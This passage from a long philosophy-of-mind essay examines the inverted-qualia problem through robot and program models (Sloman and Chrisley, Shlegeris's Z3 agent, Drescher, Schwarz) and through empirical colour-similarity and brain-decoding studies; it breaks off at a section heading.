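- It may believe that it can't fully communicate the qualities to anyone else. In a sense this is true, because some of its concepts are causally indexical.

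Chrisley and Sloman admit that the truth of the last belief is not enough to explain why people hold it, since seeing why it is true takes some philosophical skill. They say another explanation is needed but do not offer one. This weakens the simplest account of robot A, which is that A thinks its experiences are ineffable just because C_A is. A classifier gives A a concept that A cannot pass on, but something else must lead A to notice or assume that it cannot.

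Critics might also object that revisionism changes the subject, because being private and ineffable is part of what "qualia" means. The comparison with gold is a reasonable reply, but it works only if talk about qualia has a suitable cause. Talk about witches has causes too, even though witches do not exist. Chrisley and Sloman therefore require that the causes be unified enough for the word to refer to them. Whether human beings meet this requirement is an empirical question. Chrisley and Sloman accept that we may not, in which case "qualia" would refer to nothing, like "phlogiston", the name for a substance that chemists once thought burning things released. Engineers might even build robots that meet the requirement when humans do not. Those robots would have qualia and we would not, though some of them might deny it on the grounds that they were not biological.

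### Exact copies with the same history

Suppose that B received the same five signals as A, in the same order. The two classifiers now have the same standards, and the three rules for extending C_A give the same answers for every object, so the engineer no longer has to choose between the rules. Sloman and Chrisley say that asking whether B has an experience of kind C_A is still incoherent, even if the robots have exactly the same design and history. Each robot's concept is for sorting that robot's own states, however alike the two concepts are.

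The philosopher Pete Mandik rejects reasoning of this kind. In a criticism of Lycan, he supposes that Mary, who has just seen red for the first time, and her colleague Cheri are physical and experiential duplicates. He argues that each could know what it is like to be the other, and that simply being two people should not make them subjectively different. Chrisley and Sloman reply that, in one sense, even physical duplicates do not know what it is like to be each other, and that in this sense the idea of experiential duplicates is incoherent.

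Mandik's argument is stronger, because causal indexicality alone does not prevent comparison. If two people say that a cup is within reach, each means her own reach, but we can still compare how far they can reach because distance is publicly observable. Similarly, "I am hungry" refers to a different person depending on who says it, but two people can be in the same condition. The analogy with places also works less well for exact copies, since people whose frames of reference are at rest relative to each other agree about whether a cup has been put back in the same place.

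Sloman and Chrisley therefore rely on the stronger claim that C_A has no content apart from its use by A's classifier. Their own theory of reference gives a reason to doubt this. If "qualia" can refer to whatever states cause people to use the word, C_A can presumably refer to whatever property of A's states causes A to apply it. An exact copy of A has that property too when it looks at a tomato. A could not discover this by introspection, but an engineer could tell A that B has the property C_A refers to.

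Chrisley and Sloman could accept this as part of the "yes" in their answer and insist that A would be asking a different question by using a public description of the property. That would leave fairly little in dispute. The comparison makes sense, and it has a definite answer for exact copies, but one robot cannot make it merely by applying its private concept to the other.

### Whether explaining the talk explains the qualia

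The classifier helps explain why A wonders about B's red, and Sloman wants to explain philosophers' views about qualia in the same way. He proposes a variation on the Turing test in which a single design must be able to produce robots on both sides of the dispute about qualia. One robot might come to agree with Chalmers, while another, after studying philosophy, physics or psychology, might agree with Dennett that talk of qualia is a mistake. These opinions must result from mechanisms that are useful for other reasons, such as self-monitoring, and not from features added just to produce them. In 2010 Sloman said that no existing design came close to passing.

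In *Engineering Philosophy*, a mostly sympathetic commentary on Sloman's proposal, Legg doubts that philosophical disagreements can always be traced to the design of the minds that disagree. The cause might be as accidental as where a philosopher went to graduate school. Sloman can accept this, since he requires only that one design allow both opinions. Two robots with that design could disagree because they were educated differently. Legg also remarks that Sloman does not fully explain why he sets out to explain our ability to argue about consciousness instead of consciousness itself.

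Sloman thinks that if a working system reproduced every other aspect of the human mind, including dispositions to think and to want things, no substantive question about consciousness would be left. He suspects that any notion of qualia that implies something is still missing is incoherent, like the notion that the whole universe is moving left at some speed. Legg expects Chalmers to object that this begs the question, which would be a fair objection. The account of the two classifiers doesn't imply that A experiences the tomato, and a programmer could write both classifiers in a few lines without supposing that they felt anything.

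Chrisley and Sloman would not say that such a program has qualia either, because an agent with the four beliefs needs beliefs about itself, its knowledge and other minds, which a classifier with two units does not have. They add that animals and infants might have qualia without being able to form the four beliefs, if their internal states have properties of the same kind as those that produce the beliefs in other agents. Having qualia then does not depend on the ability to philosophize, but it is harder to say which internal properties count, because an infant does not talk about qualia and so gives no clue about what would cause it to.

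The revisionist's best reply to Chalmers is that a complete account of what makes people talk about qualia will include qualia if they are among the causes of that talk. Anyone who says the account leaves qualia out must therefore accept that qualia play no part in causing people to talk about them. Chalmers's inverted twins already suggest this, since the difference between their qualia never affects what they say. Some philosophers accept this consequence, but they must then also accept that when one of them asks whether another person's red is the same as his own, his red has no part in explaining why he asks.

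## Self-models that lead an agent to believe its colours could be swapped

Sloman wanted a design that would lead robots to philosophers' opinions about qualia by means of mechanisms that are useful for other reasons. In 2017 the programmer Buck Shlegeris wrote a small program that arrives at one such opinion. When a user asks about any two agents and one colour, it replies that their experiences of the colour may be the same or may differ. (It would not pass Sloman's test, because Shlegeris put the mechanisms in to get opinions of this kind.)

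*A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser, 2017) describes the program, which implements theories that Muehlhauser chose. Illusionists deny that experiences have the special properties they seem to have on introspection, so they have to explain why experiences seem to have them. The neuroscientists Nicole Marinsek and Michael Gazzaniga had complained that illusionists offered no mechanism for the illusion.

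### A program that can use only differences

The program identifies each colour by a number from 0 to 255. The number 20, for example, stands for Muehlhauser's quale of red, and 21 for a quale very close to it. The numbers form a colour wheel, so 255 and 0 differ by only 1. A user can ask the program a question or tell it that it has "experienced" a colour, which it then stores in memory as colour 1, colour 2 and so on.

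To answer a question, the program passes its axioms, the sentences that represent its knowledge, to Z3, a theorem prover that works out what follows logically from them. If the axioms imply that the answer is yes or no, the program gives that answer. If both answers are consistent with the axioms, it answers "I don't know".

The axioms give Z3 the sizes of the differences between colours but not the numbers themselves. They also give it no information about how it works or why the numbers are missing. Suppose that the program has experienced the colours 20, 30, 170, 20, 85 and 20, in that order. Its answers to three of Muehlhauser's sample questions would then be:

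| Question | What Z3 can use | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the 1st colour the same as the 6th? | The difference is 0 | Yes |
| Is the 1st colour more similar to the 2nd or the 3rd? | The differences are 10 and 106 | The 2nd |
| Is the 4th colour 20? | Nothing | I don't know |

The fourth colour is 20, and the program's memory contains that number. Muehlhauser says the program judges that each colour has some absolute value but cannot report what that value is.

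He compares this with an idea Chalmers had in 1990. Light reaches the eye with a detailed spectrum, but the parts of the brain that control speech receive only a heavily recoded pattern. A person can therefore tell red from green without being able to say how. Chalmers thought this was why colour and taste seem so strange. Shape seems less strange because vision preserves information about it much better.

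The missing numbers also explain the program's result on inversion. The program believes that other agents experience the same relations between colours as it does. When a user asks whether any two agents have the same experience of a given hue, Z3 finds that both this and its negation are possible.

### Counting the swaps that the program cannot rule out

The swaps consistent with the differences are exactly the automorphisms of the colour numbers. These are the relabellings π for which d(π(x), π(y)) = d(x, y) for every pair of colours x and y, where d(x, y) is the size of the difference between x and y.

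If the colours lay on a line instead of a wheel, d(x, y) would be |x − y|. The numbers 0 and 255 would be the only pair at distance 255, so π would have to leave both in place or exchange them:

- If π(0) = 0, then π(x) must be at distance x from 0, so π(x) = x.
- If π(0) = 255, then π(x) must be at distance x from 255, so π(x) = 255 − x.

Apart from leaving everything alone, the only possibility is to reverse the line.

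On the wheel, d(x, y) is the smaller of |x − y| and 256 − |x − y|, and π can send 0 to any number k. The number 1 is next to 0, so π must send it to k + 1 or k − 1, counting round the wheel so that 255 + 1 is 0. Each later number then has to continue in the same direction. This gives two families:

- the rotations, π(x) = k + x
- the reflections, π(x) = k − x

There are 256 rotations and 256 reflections, and only one of these 512 mappings leaves every colour in place. If the axioms also specified the direction of each difference round the wheel, they would rule out the reflections.

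An agent can therefore match another agent's colours to its own in 512 ways, and they share all their qualia in only one of these. For a single hue, such as 20, two of the matchings leave the value unchanged: the one that changes nothing and the reflection π(x) = 40 − x. These counts are not probabilities, because Z3 shows only that both answers are possible.

Human colours are less symmetrical than the wheel. Suppose an engineer adds axioms that make 64 the lightest colour and 192 the darkest, with lightness falling evenly from one to the other on both sides of the wheel. The only swap left is π(x) = 128 − x, which keeps the lightest and darkest colours in place and exchanges the two sides, much as Palmer's simplest inversion exchanges only red and green. If she then adds one difference between the two sides, no swap is left, and Z3's result will be that any two agents must have the same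 experience.

Human colour vision has asymmetries of this kind, but many people still find inversion possible after they learn about them. Their conviction therefore can't come from a correct calculation like Z3's. They may not take the asymmetries into account, or they may think each quale could have had different relations.

### Two copies with the same number

Suppose robots A and B run copies of the program, and each stores 20 when it sees a tomato. An engineer who reads their memories finds the same number in both. But the robots' axioms don't include these numbers, so neither robot can rule out that the other's experience differs from its own.

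A is right that a difference is possible, in the sense that it is consistent with A's axioms. A would be mistaken if it concluded that two copies in working order could store different numbers for the same colour. People may be making a similar mistake about themselves when they find no contradiction in inverted duplicates and conclude that such duplicates could exist.

However, the engineer could easily remove A's uncertainty. She could add an axiom that copies of the program always store the same number for the same colour, and Z3 would then derive that A and B have the same experience. Or she could tell A the numbers of two colours it has seen, and unless those colours were opposite each other on the wheel, A could work out all its other numbers from the differences. Nobody knows of any facts that would settle the question for a person who wonders about someone else's red. That person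 might learn everything about both brains and still wonder. The program reproduces this uncertainty but does not explain why information about the brain seems unable to remove it.

### What first-order logic could not express

Muehlhauser doesn't think that the program is a compelling reply to critics of illusionism, or that it comes close to being something whose interests matter morally. He had hoped that successive versions would show more features of human consciousness, until researchers found it hard to name a missing one. He had also guessed that trying to program theories would reveal about one in five to be subtly incoherent or needlessly complicated, or clarify it in some other interesting way. He lowered that estimate after trying a few. Much of the code served only to run the theorem prover, and he expected that hardly anyone would read an explanation of a program with ten mechanisms.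 He and Shlegeris decided not to continue.

Shlegeris wrote the axioms in first-order logic, which has symbols for "all", "some", "and" and "not". He lists three ideas that he could not express in it:

- He wanted to express the claim that A and B could never find out whether their qualia are the same, whatever questions they asked each other. He believes that this would need modal logic, which has symbols for necessity and possibility.
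- He thinks that people casually assume that others see colours as they do, until someone describes the inverted spectrum and they realise that their beliefs are consistent with it. First-order logic has no way to represent a belief that an agent holds by default and gives up when it hears an argument.
- David Armstrong suggested in 1968 that people who fail to perceive some feature in a thing sometimes conclude that they perceive its absence. The axioms could not describe a process of reasoning like this one.

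No conversation between the two robots could reveal whether B has the same numbers as A, and someone outside them can prove it. B's answers depend only on the differences between its colours' numbers. If an engineer added 50 to each of B's numbers, counting round the wheel, the differences would stay the same and so would the answers. A can report that it doesn't know whether B's red is the same as its own, but it can't report that asking B would never help. Locke believed that asking would never help his two men, and that claim is a large part of what makes inversion puzzling.

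Armstrong's suggestion may also help explain why people go further than the program. Someone who does not perceive that her experience of red is a brain state might mistakenly think she perceives that it isn't one. She would then seem to have positive evidence that a physical duplicate could have a different experience.

### Symbols that a program can only compare

Muehlhauser compares the program's colour numbers to the "gensyms" in a theory by the computer scientist Gary Drescher. In the programming language Lisp, a gensym is a new symbol generated when a program needs one. In *Good and Real* (2006), Drescher uses gensyms as objects that a program can test only for sameness, without detecting what makes them the same or different. He suggests that qualia are similar. A person can tell that a tomato and a strawberry look the same in colour and that a leaf looks different, but introspection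 does not reveal what distinguishes the experience of red from the experience of green.

This is part of a larger theory. Tom Clark, in a 2006 review also titled *Good and Real*, explains that for Drescher, consciousness is the process by which a system represents its own acts of representing, not something extra that the process generates. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, interviewed Drescher about which beings deserve moral concern, and gensyms were discussed as one possible component of consciousness.

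If an agent has four gensyms for red, yellow, green and blue and can test them only for sameness, all 24 ways of rearranging them are automorphisms. If it can also compare distances and the four colours are equally spaced round a wheel, only 8 are. Drescher's comparison therefore explains why a person might think that any two colours could be swapped, even red and orange, but not why orange looks more like red than like blue. Shlegeris's program can account for judgements of similarity, but it would stop finding inversion possible if its colours were as asymmetrical as ours. A better model of human belief might combine the two by representing how similar its colours are while treating each colour as a separate item that only happens to have those similarities.

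Two robots running the same Lisp program would each generate their own symbol for red. The test for whether two symbols are the same works only within one running program, so neither robot could use it to compare its symbol with the other's. An engineer could compare where the two machines store their symbols, but the program does not use those locations, so it is hard to see why a match would mean that the robots had the same quale. Sloman and Chrisley reached a similar conclusion about concepts that a robot forms for its own states.

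### Sensor variables and an imaginary dimension

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a theory that explains more fully why physical information seems not to help. *Imaginary Foundations* (2018) starts from a problem about learning from the senses. On the standard account, a rational agent learns by becoming certain of something and adjusting its other beliefs to fit. But when robot A's camera responds to a tomato, it isn't obvious what A should become certain of. A can't be certain that there is a tomato, because the light might be misleading, and it may have no beliefs about the circuits in its camera.

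Schwarz solves this by giving the agent's beliefs an extra, "imaginary" dimension. Suppose A has a sensor variable with two values, s and t. When the camera responds, A becomes certain that the variable has one of these values. The value does not describe the tomato or the camera, but it is useful because A has beliefs about how likely each value is in different circumstances.

For example, let A think at first that a tomato and a leaf are equally likely to be in front of it. It expects s with probability 0.9 if the object is a tomato, and with probability 0.2 if it is a leaf. When A becomes certain of s, the probability of a tomato rises to

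(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82.

If an engineer swaps s and t wherever they occur, including in A's expectations, A will still arrive at 0.82. The values affect the result only through their connections with other beliefs, as the codes did in the double swap.

Schwarz's *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts* (2019) uses this method of processing to explain why experiences seem to have properties that the physical facts do not determine. "The value is s" is not equivalent to any statement about the physical world. A can therefore add either "the value is s" or "the value is t" to a complete physical description of its surroundings and circuits without contradicting itself. It will seem to A that it has directly learned something that the physical facts do not determine, and that a physically identical world could have given it the other value.

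This corrects a weakness in Shlegeris's program, where learning two numbers could remove A's uncertainty. If Schwarz's agent is told that its register contains 17, it learns one more physical fact, and it can still wonder whether a register containing 17 had to be accompanied by s. But an agent uses Schwarz's variable to process its own sensory input. To wonder about inversion between agents, A must also suppose that B has a value of the same kind, and A's sensory input gives it no reason to suppose this.

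### What other self-models add

In *Mind and Mechanism* (2001), the computer scientist Drew McDermott argued that an agent has experiences if it models itself as having them. Such a model is useful because a robot that sees a straight stick half under water, for example, needs to represent that the stick looks bent but isn't. The model can leave out how the robot's circuits produce the look of things, and so it doesn't explain why red things look the way they do. If a quale is only an item in a self-model, exact copies of a robot have matching items, and there is no further fact about whether their qualia match. Each copy could still wonder whether the other sees red the same way, because its model doesn't represent qualia as only items in a self-model.

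The neuroscientist Michael Graziano introduces his theory by asking how to build a robot that says it is aware of things and describes its awareness as people do. He thinks the brain has a simplified model of its own attention, which leaves out the neurons and represents attention as a non-physical grasp of whatever one is attending to. The theory explains why an agent claims to be aware of red, but not why red looks one way and green another, so it bears on inversion only indirectly. Because the brain's model leaves out the mechanism of awareness, it also leaves out anything that would tie that mechanism to one quale.

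The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that people cannot introspect the processing that produces their self-model, so they do not recognise it as a model, and their experiences seem directly present to them. But he also gives a reason to doubt that each experience has a quale its owner could recognise anywhere. Following the philosopher Diana Raffman, he points out that people remember exact shades poorly, which Liu also discussed. Someone who can't pick out an exact shade again the next day has little basis for saying that her twin might have that very quale.

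François Kammerer proposes an explanation of why people think they cannot be wrong about their own experiences. Muehlhauser takes his account of it from a summary by Keith Frankish. According to Kammerer, introspection relies on an innate theory of mind. This theory says that a fallacious experience of something affects us in the same way as a veridical (accurate) one, except that the thing is absent. A person who applies the theory to an experience E will reason as follows:

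1. Suppose that I have a fallacious experience of E. Then I am affected as I would be by a veridical experience of E, but E is absent.
2. Whenever I have a veridical experience of E, I have E.
3. So if I am affected in that way, I have E.
4. E is therefore both present and absent, which is impossible.

The third step follows from the second only if being affected in that way is enough for having E. Under the innate theory it is enough, but a real introspective mechanism could malfunction and produce the same effect without E. Shlegeris built a version of Kammerer's idea into the program, which concludes that nobody can be mistaken about what they have experienced. Muehlhauser admits that the program would illustrate illusionism better if this conclusion were clearly a mistake, and says that they chose not to do the extra work.

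Kammerer's idea helps explain the belief in inversion. An agent that cannot say what value its red has might conclude only that it knows little about its own states. If it also believes that it cannot be wrong about them, it will think that it knows its red perfectly but can't put that knowledge into words. It would then naturally suppose that another agent knows its own red equally well and that the two reds might differ. In 2022 the philosopher Daniel Shabasson combined similar elements in a theory of why people believe in qualia. He argued that introspection does not reveal the nature of sensory states and that people still take it to be infallible.

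### Whether explaining the belief undermines it

The "hard problem" of consciousness, as Chalmers calls it, is to explain why physical processes give rise to experience. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2018), he discusses the separate problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem. In a 2017 online question-and-answer session that Muehlhauser quotes, Chalmers said that illusionists' explanations were usually very sketchy, but that philosophers and scientists "of all stripes" could work on better ones.

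If such an explanation succeeds, an illusionist can argue like this:

1. Facts about how an agent processes information fully explain why it believes that a duplicate could have different qualia.
2. The explanation doesn't mention qualia of the disputed kind, so the agent would have the belief whether or not there were any.
3. The belief is therefore no evidence that there are any.

Chalmers replies that explaining a judgement does not show that it is false. A neuroscientist might explain someone's belief that 7 is a prime number by describing only that person's brain, and 7 would still be prime. This is correct, but the illusionist claims only that the belief is not evidence for qualia. Chalmers can add that the evidence is experience itself, with which each person is directly acquainted. An illusionist will answer that the conviction of being so acquainted is another belief to explain,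 and that Kammerer has begun to explain it.

In Shlegeris's original program, each colour has an absolute value, because the numbers are stored in memory. Suppose an engineer builds a second version that never stores a colour number. She types in only the 15 differences between six colours and gives Z3 the same axioms. Both versions answer every question in the same way, but the second version's belief in absolute values is false. Illusionists can point out that the answers are therefore no evidence of hidden values, but Chalmers can point out that explaining the answers doesn't rule out hidden values, since the same explanation applies to the original program, which does have them.

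The essay *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* uses similar reasoning against an argument it attributes to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argued that people would be extraordinarily unlikely to talk about qualia if they had none, so someone who knew all the physical facts could infer from this talk that people have qualia. The essay replies that beings without qualia would still talk about the "mysterious redness of red". If so, what people say about qualia doesn't show whether they have any.

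Illusionists can also object that if qualia don't help cause people's belief in them, it would be a remarkable coincidence if that belief were true. Chalmers can reply by appealing to his principle of organisational invariance. If a law of nature guarantees that any system organised like a human brain has experiences, the belief will be true wherever that organisation produces it. But the law does not support the belief that qualia could be inverted, because Chalmers himself holds that it prevents inversion between duplicates in the actual world. He defends that belief mainly on the grounds that we find no contradiction when we reflect on an inverted duplicate. Z3 also finds no contradiction, but only because its axioms leave out the numbers.

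Chalmers could answer that more information would remove the program's ignorance, whereas it seems that no amount of physical information would remove ours. This answer works well against Shlegeris's program but less well against Schwarz's theory, which predicts that physical information would seem unable to remove our ignorance even if the world were purely physical. It is an empirical question whether human brains process sensory information as Schwarz's theory describes.

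Chalmers also argues that people sometimes feel pain, but that nobody would if strong illusionism were true. Schwarz agrees that people feel pain, although he regards the appearance of non-physical properties as an illusion. In his own summary of *From Sensor Variables to Phenomenal Facts*, he says that it is all right to hold and express beliefs about phenomenal properties, even though they don't track anything in "metaphysical reality". This defence is more persuasive for beliefs about pain than for beliefs about inversion, because the belief that someone is in pain leads people to help him, while the belief that his colours are undetectably inverted gives nobody a reason to do anything.

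Chalmers's 2018 paper drew 39 commentaries. He replied in 2020 in three articles, one of which deals with arguments that explaining the belief undermines it. *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns* offers a different realist defence of qualia. It takes illusionists to claim that the concept of a quality in experience applies to nothing, and argues that sensory qualities are real because thinking with concepts requires a format that is not itself conceptual. Even if this is right, two agents need not use the same format. The robots in the double swap, for example, use different but equally real codes for the same colours.

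In an online discussion of the essay *inverting qualia with group theory*, the essayist and a reader disagreed about whether the symmetries of colour support illusionism. The reader thought they support realism. He compared having an experience to choosing a coordinate system, because it picks out one of several equivalent arrangements as what things are like "for me now". The essayist asked why, in that case, the twin's body should contain only one conscious perceiver. There could be six perceivers with three interchangeable colour channels, or 512 on the wheel in Shlegeris's program, each with a different arrangement of qualia, and there would be no fact about which arrangement belonged to that body.

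The essayist conceded that the analysis found no severe problem with inversion. An illusionist might have expected one, so the essayist counted this as weak evidence for realism. But they thought the comparison with coordinate systems favours physics. In relativity, the idea that lengths differ between frames of reference led to new predictions, whereas the idea that twins have different qualia does not appear to predict anything.

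## Measurements of colour experience across people

Nobody could measure a difference between inverted duplicates, but humans are only roughly alike in design, and some of the differences between them affect what they say about colours or how their brains respond.

### Small shifts in normal colour vision

In 1968 Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people which single wavelength of light looked unique green to them, meaning neither bluish nor yellowish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the answers ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light only 15 nanometres from someone's unique green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. A light of 505 nanometres would therefore look yellowish green to someone whose unique green is at 490 and bluish green to someone whose unique green is at 520, although both pass the standard tests for normal colour vision. The causes of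 this variation include differences in the lens of the eye and in the pigments that absorb light in the retina.

Block calls such cases "shifted spectra". Over a small range of greens, the quale one person has on seeing a certain patch may be the quale another person has on seeing a slightly bluer patch. Shifts actually occur, so philosophers can use them in some arguments without having to defend their possibility, as they must with inversion. These include arguments against theories on which what an experience represents fixes its quale. If the 505-nanometre light gives two people different qualia, these theories imply that the light looks a different colour to each of them. Then either one of two normal perceivers is wrong about the light, with no obvious way to say which, or the light has both colours.

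A shift does not threaten functionalism, because the two people are not functional duplicates. They pick different lights as unique green, which is how the experimenters found the shift. The description of the shift also assumes that the Frege–Schlick view is false.

### Exchanged pigments

A much larger difference could arise in the cones, the retinal cells that make colour vision possible. Two of the three types, L and M, normally contain pigments that respond best to long and medium wavelengths respectively. The pigments are very similar, and in 2026 the Nagoya Institute of Technology reported experiments indicating that three amino acids account for most of the difference in their sensitivity.

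Some people are red–green blind because their L cones contain the M pigment, and others because their M cones contain the L pigment. A person with both abnormalities would have the two pigments swapped, which is called pseudonormal vision. Nida-Rümelin asked in 1996 whether this was an actual case of inverted qualia. Ross reports that nobody had detected a pseudonormal person, though Palmer thinks a very small number probably exist.

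As a simple model of what the exchange might do, suppose that a later cell subtracts the M cones' response from the L cones' response. Light from a tomato produces a response of 8 in the L pigment and 3 in the M pigment, and light from a leaf produces 4 and 7.

| | Normal person | Pseudonormal person |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 8 − 3 = +5 | 3 − 8 = −5 |
| Leaf | 4 − 7 = −3 | 7 − 4 = +3 |

A pseudonormal child would learn to say "red" when this signal was negative, and would then use colour words like everyone else. This is close to the double swap, because genes exchange the codes in the eye and learning exchanges them again when the child matches words to them.

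Development might cancel the exchange much earlier. In the model, this depends on what determines whether a cone is connected to the later cell as an L cone or an M cone. If it is something other than the pigment, the signal is reversed. But if the connections depend on how each cone responds to light, a cone with the L pigment will be connected as an L cone, and a tomato will produce +5 as usual. The person's visual system would then work like anyone else's, and the exchanged pigments would give no reason to expect exchanged qualia. The cancellation might also happen at some stage between the retina and speech, with the signals reversed only up to that stage.

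According to Ross, Palmer recognises that even if the reversal survives, inferring inverted qualia from it also requires phenomenal internalism, the view that qualia depend only on the perceiver's internal physical properties. An externalist can hold that the tomato's surface helps determine the quale, and that −5 is another way of realising the usual experience of red. Nida-Rümelin argues that internalism is fundamental to colour science and that the science's success supports it. Ross disagrees because he thinks colour scientists' claims about how colours feel rest on introspection, not on their science. He seems to be right, since an externalist would predict the same colour matches and discriminations as an internalist.

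Internalism may not be enough either. As in Block's example of the X-oscillations, a functionalist can tie the quale to a wider brain state and conclude that the child has the normal quale of red. The condition might also be noticed. Ross reports Broackes's argument that vivid red and vivid green differ enough in lightness for a reversal to show in behaviour.

### Matching colours without labels

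When researchers compare two people's judgements of similarity, they usually assume that a red patch gives both people corresponding experiences. They line up one person's rating for red and orange with the other person's rating for red and orange, and calculate how well such ratings agree. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, introduced a method that drops this assumption. It has four main steps:

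1. Participants see two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rate how different they look.
2. A program gives every colour a position in a 20-dimensional space so that the distances between positions fit the ratings as closely as possible. This produces a table of distances for each group of participants.
3. An algorithm looks for the way of matching one group's colours with the other's that best preserves the distances. It has no information about which colour is which.
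4. The researchers put the labels back and count how many colours the algorithm matched with themselves.

Suppose that there are only three colours. In one group's table, red and orange are at distance 2, red and blue at distance 5, and orange and blue at distance 6. In the other group's table, the colours have no names. The distance between p and q is 6, between p and r it is 3, and between q and r it is 5. For each possible matching, take the differences between corresponding distances, square them and add them up:

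| Red, orange and blue matched with | Calculation | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| r, p, q | (2 − 3)² + (5 − 5)² + (6 − 6)² | 1 |
| p, r, q | (2 − 3)² + (5 − 6)² + (6 − 5)² | 3 |
| r, q, p | (2 − 5)² + (5 − 3)² + (6 − 6)² | 13 |
| q, r, p | (2 − 5)² + (5 − 6)² + (6 − 3)² | 19 |
| p, q, r | (2 − 6)² + (5 − 3)² + (6 − 5)² | 21 |
| q, p, r | (2 − 6)² + (5 − 5)² + (6 − 3)² | 25 |

The best matching pairs r with red, p with orange and q with blue. The next best swaps red and orange, because similar colours have similar distances to the other colours and so are the easiest to confuse.

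Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which can be matched in more than 10¹⁴⁴ ways, so nobody could check them all. They used a technique called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which allows a colour to be divided among several partners. Let D be one group's table of distances and D′ the other's, and let G(i, k) be the share of colour i that goes to colour k. The algorithm looks for the shares that minimise the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

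(D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² × G(i, k) × G(j, l).

The shares must use every colour in both groups equally. If each colour goes entirely to one partner, this sum is the mismatch in the example multiplied by a constant. The search can get stuck at a matching that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so the researchers ran it 200 times from random starting points and kept the result with the lowest mismatch.

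The method relies on the asymmetries of colour space. If the colours could be rearranged without changing the table of distances, at least two matchings would be equally good and the algorithm would have no basis for choosing between them.

### Typical and colour-blind groups

The participants were 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind. The researchers checked the second group with an online version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for numbers hidden among coloured dots. Most of the colour-blind group probably had some form of red–green colour blindness.

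No participant rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people at a time and compared groups, not individuals. They repeated each comparison with 20 random pairs of groups. The table gives the average percentage of colours for which the same colour in the other group was the best match, or among the best three or five:

| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
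|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Within the typical groups, the algorithm missed the exact colour nearly half the time, but its errors were rarely large, and many of the 93 colours closely resemble one another.

The colour-blind and typical groups failed to match even though their tables were fairly well correlated (0.66 in one example, against 0.88 for two typical groups). In simulations by Kawakita and colleagues, tables with correlations of about 0.7 produced matchings that ranged from nearly perfect to no better than chance. They think the real matching failed because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people. A shortage of ratings can't explain the failure, since colour-blind groups with the same number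 of ratings matched each other well. However, colour-blind participants did a slightly different version of the task, with different screen positions and a scale from −4 to 4 (without 0) instead of 0 to 7, which may have contributed to the mismatch.

Pooling also hides differences between individuals, such as shifts in unique green, which would largely average out in a group of 128. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that comparing two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, and the University of Tokyo said it planned such comparisons as a follow-up. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study in which Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues extended the approach to young children, comparing their judgements of colour similarity with those of adults.

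The method can detect some inversions. Let D(x, y) be how different colours x and y look to most people, and suppose that when a woman sees any colour x, she has the experience that others have when they see σ(x). If she judges similarity by how her experiences feel, she will rate the difference between x and y as D(σ(x), σ(y)). Provided D has no non-trivial automorphism, the best matching will pair her x with other people's σ(x). If σ exchanges reds and greens, for example, the algorithm will match her reds with their greens. This did not happen with the typical groups, which is evidence that such inversions are uncommon. But the method would miss an inversion that left every similarity judgement unchanged, because the tables would be identical and the algorithm would match red with red.

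### Predicting colours from other people's brains

Brain imaging offers a comparison that does not depend on what people say. Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, identified the colour people were looking at from activity in several areas of the visual cortex. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels wanted to know whether a program could do this for a person whose own responses to colour it had never used. The University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025) summarises their experiment, and Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, gives more detail:

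1. Fifteen adults lay in a functional MRI scanner and watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across their visual field. The scans showed which parts of each person's visual cortex responded to which locations.
2. Using only these scans, a computer model learned how patterns of activity in one brain correspond to patterns in another.
3. The participants then watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness, while they concentrated on a central dot.
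4. A program learned to classify the colours from some participants' responses and then classified those seen by another participant.

The program did significantly better than chance, which is one in three when guessing among three colours. Dolan gives no percentage, and a program can reliably beat chance while still making many mistakes. According to ZME Science, the areas where it succeeded included LO1, in which Brouwer and Heeger had been unable to decode colour.

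The prediction worked partly because responses to colour vary with location in the visual field. In some visual areas, for example, the parts that process the centre of gaze responded more strongly to yellow, and the parts that process the periphery to red or green. The Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* adds that these maps differ between visual areas but are consistent across people. It is unclear what these maps have to do with how red looks. The evidence is also limited. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* notes that all 15 participants had normal colour vision and that functional MRI measures activity over millimetres of tissue, so it may miss how individual neurons encode colour.

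A 2026 study, *Leveraging Cross-Subject Transfer Learning and Signal Augmentation for Enhanced RGB Color Decoding*, used scalp electrodes instead. Its most robust system was a neural network that drew on recordings from other people, which again suggests that people's responses to colour have something in common.

Brain scans might also identify a pseudonormal person, whom ordinary colour vision tests would miss. If the person's swapped cone pigments reversed the red-green signals that reach the cortex, a program trained on other people's brain scans might classify the person's response to a red tomato as a response to green.

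Bannert does not claim to have shown that people have the same colour experiences. He told Dolan that the relation between neural processes and consciousness "may still differ wildly across people". If he means that two brains that are exactly alike might have different experiences, he disagrees with the almost universal view that the laws of nature rule this out. But the experiment found only a rough similarity between brains, and people's qualia could depend on details that the scanner cannot detect. To conclude that two people share the quale of red, one must assume that the similarities the scanner detects are the ones that fix qualia.

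### From the same structure to the same experience

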